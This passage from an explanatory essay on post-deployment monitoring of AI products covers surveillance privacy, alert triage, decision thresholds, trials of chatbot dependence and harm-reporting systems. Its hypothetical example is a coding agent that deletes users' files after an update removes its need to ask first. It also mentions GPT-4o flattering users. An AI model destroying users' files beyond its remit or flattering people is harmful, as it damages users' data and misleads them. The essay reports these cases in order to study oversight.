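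A government that reads posts about AI will also see citizens' political opinions and private details. Someone who writes about losing a job to AI may blame a minister, and someone who writes about therapy may reveal an illness. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that a British government unit set up to counter disinformation had collected posts by journalists, academics and members of parliament who criticised the government's pandemic policies. The government replied that the unit did not monitor individuals. This case suggests that monitoring set up for a narrow purpose can expand to include political speech, or at least give people good reason to fear that it has.

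Stein and Dunlop raise a similar concern about private conversations. They compare scanning AI chats to a much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on people's phones. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would protect consumers' privacy but miss companion chatbots, where much of the reported harm has occurred.

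Fear of surveillance can also distort the data. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US mass surveillance. If people knew that officials were reading a forum about chatbots, those with the most painful experiences might stop posting there, and the monitor would then record a fall in harm even if actual harm had not changed.

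The U.S. Privacy Act of 1974 offers some protection by generally barring federal agencies from keeping records of how individuals exercise their right to free speech, though it has exceptions, including one for law enforcement. Governments can reduce the risk further by paying independent researchers to do the monitoring and taking only totals from them. Totals can show whether posts about emotional dependence have doubled without identifying anyone who posted. A regulator investigating a particular death needs to know who was involved, but it can get that information from the family or, with legal authority, from the company.

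## What should a decision-maker do when an alert arrives?

Most alerts need no action, and somebody has to find the few that do. Every day, a program used by public health officials in England examines more than 12,000 series of figures, such as calls to a medical helpline about fever, and raises about 100 alarms. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) covers the records of 67,505 alarms. Officials judged about one in 1,000 important enough to pass on to colleagues, and kept watching another six in 1,000.

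Under one written procedure for public health alarms, an analyst gives each alarm up to three points on each of four questions: how large the rise is, whether the alarm is a repeat, whether several data systems show the rise at once, and whether the rise goes against the national trend. If the total is high enough, a senior epidemiologist usually looks at the season, the place, the patients' ages and the severity of the illness. Officials then issue an alert, keep monitoring or do nothing.

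### Five checks, cheapest first

A team that monitors an AI product could work in a similar way. Suppose a monitor tracks posts about a coding agent and sends an alert because 40 posts this week describe the agent deleting a user's files, up from 12 in an average week.

1. *Read a sample of the posts.* This rules out jokes, copies and posts that the software misunderstood. Of the 40 posts, 14 repeat one widely shared story, which leaves 26 first-hand accounts. Reading earlier weeks in the same way cuts the average from 12 to 8.
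2. *Confirm that collection and labelling did not change.* This rules out a rise that the monitor itself created. The team switched to a new labelling model last month, and the new model finds more cases in the old posts too. The average goes up to 10.
3. *Find a denominator.* This rules out growth in use as the whole explanation. People now run 30% more sessions with the agent than before, so the team should expect 13 posts. The 26 accounts are still twice that number.
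4. *Look for the same change in an independent data stream.* This makes a mere burst of posting unlikely. Requests to customer support for help with lost files have also doubled relative to sessions.
5. *Compare the timing with product changes.* This rules out updates that came after the rise began. The rise started two days after an update let the agent run clean-up commands without asking. Users who have not installed the update report no increase, which is stronger evidence than the dates alone.

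The first two checks take a few hours and may end the inquiry. A regulator can often do them alone, but needs the company's help with the session counts and support requests.

People who monitor disease outbreaks follow much the same order. In *Estimating the Effectiveness of Early Control Measures through School Absenteeism Surveillance*, researchers in rural China first looked for errors and duplicates, then for a link between the absent pupils, and only then sent investigators to the school. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* explains that reading individual cases can show an apparent cluster to be several people in one household, or homeless patients whose recorded address is a hospital.

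People may not follow a written procedure. In a Canadian study, *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, health agencies with a standard protocol looked for alternative explanations for 24% of alerts, compared with 8% at agencies without one. The difference came mainly from agencies that served large populations, and it disappeared by the second year. But agencies without the protocol were more likely to check whether cases clustered by time, place or type of patient, so agencies with it may partly have replaced one check with another.

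### When to act

A decision-maker rarely has certainty, even after five checks. The choice depends on the probability that the harm is real, *p*, and on two costs. *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* is the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is better when the expected cost of doing nothing is higher:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

In the earlier example of a company with 200 indicators, an alert had a 29% chance of being right. If a step is minor and easy to reverse, *M* might be nine times *F*. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the company should take the step. If a restriction would do as much damage after a false alarm as it would prevent after a true one, the threshold is 50%, and the company should not impose it. At 29%, action is justified whenever *M* is more than about 2.4 times *F*.

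However, the 29% is only the chance that the indicator has really changed, and a real rise in posts can have a harmless cause. If half of real rises come from a harm, the chance that an alert reflects a harm is about 15%, which still justifies the low-effort step.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors must often treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Because *B* counts only the benefit of treating, *M* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a warning would prevent a fifth of the damage, an *M* of nine times *F* shrinks to 1.8 times *F*. The threshold then rises from 10% to 36%, so a 29% alert no longer justifies the warning.

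They also add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. With AI products, the two harms fall on different people. The company pays for an unnecessary rollback, while users lose the files, so a company that considers only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

Another data stream can change the decision. In the earlier example, agreement from an independent second stream raised the share of correct alerts from 29% to 87%. If that stream shows no change, as it would for 20% of the 4 true alerts and 95% of the 9.75 false ones, the probability falls instead:

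(4 × 0.20) ÷ (4 × 0.20 + 9.75 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

A test that agreed with the alert would raise the probability that the alert is correct above the 50% threshold for the costly restriction, and one that disagreed would lower it below the 10% threshold for the cheap step. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) recommends testing in this situation. It advises doctors to withhold treatment if the disease is very unlikely, treat at once if it is very likely, and order a test in between. A software company can also take a reversible step while it waits for the result.

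### Matching the action to the evidence

The table applies the rule to the deleted files. The ratios are invented, but the order should hold for many products.

| Action | M ÷ F | Threshold | Evidence that would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further study | 99 | 1% | The alert itself |
| Targeted safety test | 49 | 2% | One credible post with enough detail to reproduce |
| Warning or change of default | 9 | 10% | Several first-hand accounts of the same fault |
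| Rollback | 2 | 33% | A second data stream, and timing that matches an update |
| Rule for all companies | 1 | 50% | The same harm in several products, and an estimate of how many people it affects |

On the first day, engineers can ask the agent to clear a cache in disposable copies of a folder and see what it deletes. They need to repeat the test many times. If the agent deletes the wrong files in 1% of runs, they have a 37% chance of missing the fault in 100 runs and a 5% chance in 300.

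The company can meanwhile make the agent ask before it deletes anything. This delays users by a few seconds, and the company can reverse it the next day. It should not add a warning after every alert, because people who see too many warnings click through them without reading. If support requests confirm the problem and asking first does not stop the losses, the company should roll back the update.

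This alert may reflect one company's bug, so a regulator should not write a rule based on it. The regulator could ask other companies how often their agents delete files by mistake. If several have the same problem, a rule requiring agents to ask before any permanent deletion would be easier to defend.

### What an experiment can settle

The company can also test the prompt by using it in a random half of sessions. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes files in one session in 10,000, and the prompt halves that rate. With a million sessions in each group, the company should see about 100 cases without the prompt and 50 with it. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

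Emotional dependence is much harder to study. Decision-makers can't tell from the rise in posts about therapy and companionship whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. OpenAI and MIT tried to find out with a randomised trial, published in March 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI.

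The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The nine resulting groups had about 109 people each and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot in total. The researchers measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, contact with other people on a scale of 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales of 1 to 5.

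The differences between groups were small. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than those who used text. People who discussed personal subjects scored 0.03 higher on loneliness than those who chose their own subjects, but 0.06 lower on dependence.

Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the chatbot version affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Those who typed for six minutes a day may differ in other ways from those who talked for six minutes.

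The result closest to the public worry is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to spend, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the difference. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of about 28, far less than some people spend with an AI companion.

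The trial gives less support to the idea that emotional conversations are the main danger. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. A company that responded to posts about therapy by blocking personal subjects might therefore not reduce dependence.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain both changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that included a group without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games, and the trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only fairly large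 effects, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Both trials were too small to reveal much about severe crises, which are rare. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A more useful trial would recruit heavy users, give a random half of them reminders to take a break, and compare the two groups several months later.

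### Asking people to report problems

People are more likely to post about problems that are funny or shocking. Examples of GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly on social media because anyone could produce an absurd one. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that a fault may never attract attention if it affects few people and makes for a dull post. They propose a reporting system for each AI product, open to everyone the product affects, including users' relatives. People could attach a transcript, describe what happened over several weeks, and say how serious they think it was.

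Different organisers can act on the reports in different ways. An AI company can roll back an update, but it can also ignore the findings. A hospital that uses an AI tool to write up appointments can change its guidance to doctors. A charity or regulator can apply pressure from outside but knows little beyond what people report.

Dai and colleagues insist that the organiser of a reporting system should combine the reports and decide which patterns will lead to action. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from patterns in those complaints. By contrast, officials search VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system, for side effects that people report unusually often. Similarly, a system called FairFare combined pay records from rideshare drivers into statistics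 that helped to change legislation.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for such reports. It checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the product's users. Suppose Windows users are 30% of the coding agent's users but send 60% of the reports about deleted files. They are overrepresented by a factor of two. They may also be readier to report a loss, so the analyst has to assume a limit, such as 1.25 times the average number of reports per loss. Their risk is then at least 1.6 times the average:

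(60% ÷ 30%) ÷ 1.25 = 1.6

The test uses the same betting method as PuLSE, which Jessica Dai also led, so it can run after every report without adding false alarms. The researchers replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. Set to flag groups overrepresented by a factor of more than two, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports and before researchers had confirmed the risk to young men. As in PuLSE's replay, the team had the benefit of hindsight, because it already knew which side effect to examine.

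They also simulated complaints about refused mortgages, using real lending data that let them check the answers. With the lowest threshold they tried, a factor of 1.2, the test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group, depending on who was assumed to complain. The first group it flagged had a true risk of about 1.7 times the average. With a threshold of 1.8, it needed thousands of reports, and in one simulation it had flagged no group after 40,000.

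Purpose-built systems remove only some of the bias in public posts. The test needs each group's share of users, which usually only the company can supply. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, and a wrong assumption about them can make a safe group look harmed. Campaigners can flood the system with reports, and people who have never heard of it won't send any. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a new form for reporting AI flaws, lists 15 existing reporting systems and finds that even AI researchers were often unaware of their options. Independent systems may also close when their funding ends.

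### Deciding in advance

A team can choose its thresholds and responses before any alert arrives. For the coding agent, it might write a rule that applies if first-hand reports of deleted files per session double and support requests also rise. Engineers would then have 24 hours to make the agent ask before deleting files, and they would review the decision after two weeks.

The main argument for writing down a threshold in advance is that people judge evidence differently once they know what they would lose by acting on it. A manager who has just launched an update has reasons to see complaints as noise, and OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts before releasing the flattering update in April 2025. A written threshold exposes a decision to set aside warnings, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to the threshold. It also saves time, because the team has already argued about the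 trade-offs. Governments face similar choices when they set up a reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says they must specify which events count, what a report should contain, who must or may send one, and who will receive the information.

Critics can reply that thresholds set in advance will not cover unforeseen harms. Hardly anyone in 2023 would have set a threshold for posts about grief over a discontinued chatbot. A company could also set thresholds so high that it never has to act, or treat everything below them as safe.

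England's health records give this objection some support. Alarms that led to an alert had an average first score of 6.8 on a scale of 0 to 12, while those that led to no action averaged 5.0. Some low-scoring alarms still mattered. Lake and colleagues trained software on the scores and other recorded details, and their best version recognised only 51.5% of the alerts that officials had issued. The officials evidently used knowledge that the records did not contain.

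The English procedure lets analysts use that knowledge. They can override the scores, and they can add an event that no alarm picked up, which they did for about one record in 1,000. An AI company could similarly set fixed responses for the harms it can name and a deadline for examining anything else. For example, it could promise to have someone read a sample of posts within a week whenever any subject grows by half, whether or not it looks harmful. This rule would have required someone to read the posts thanking ChatGPT.
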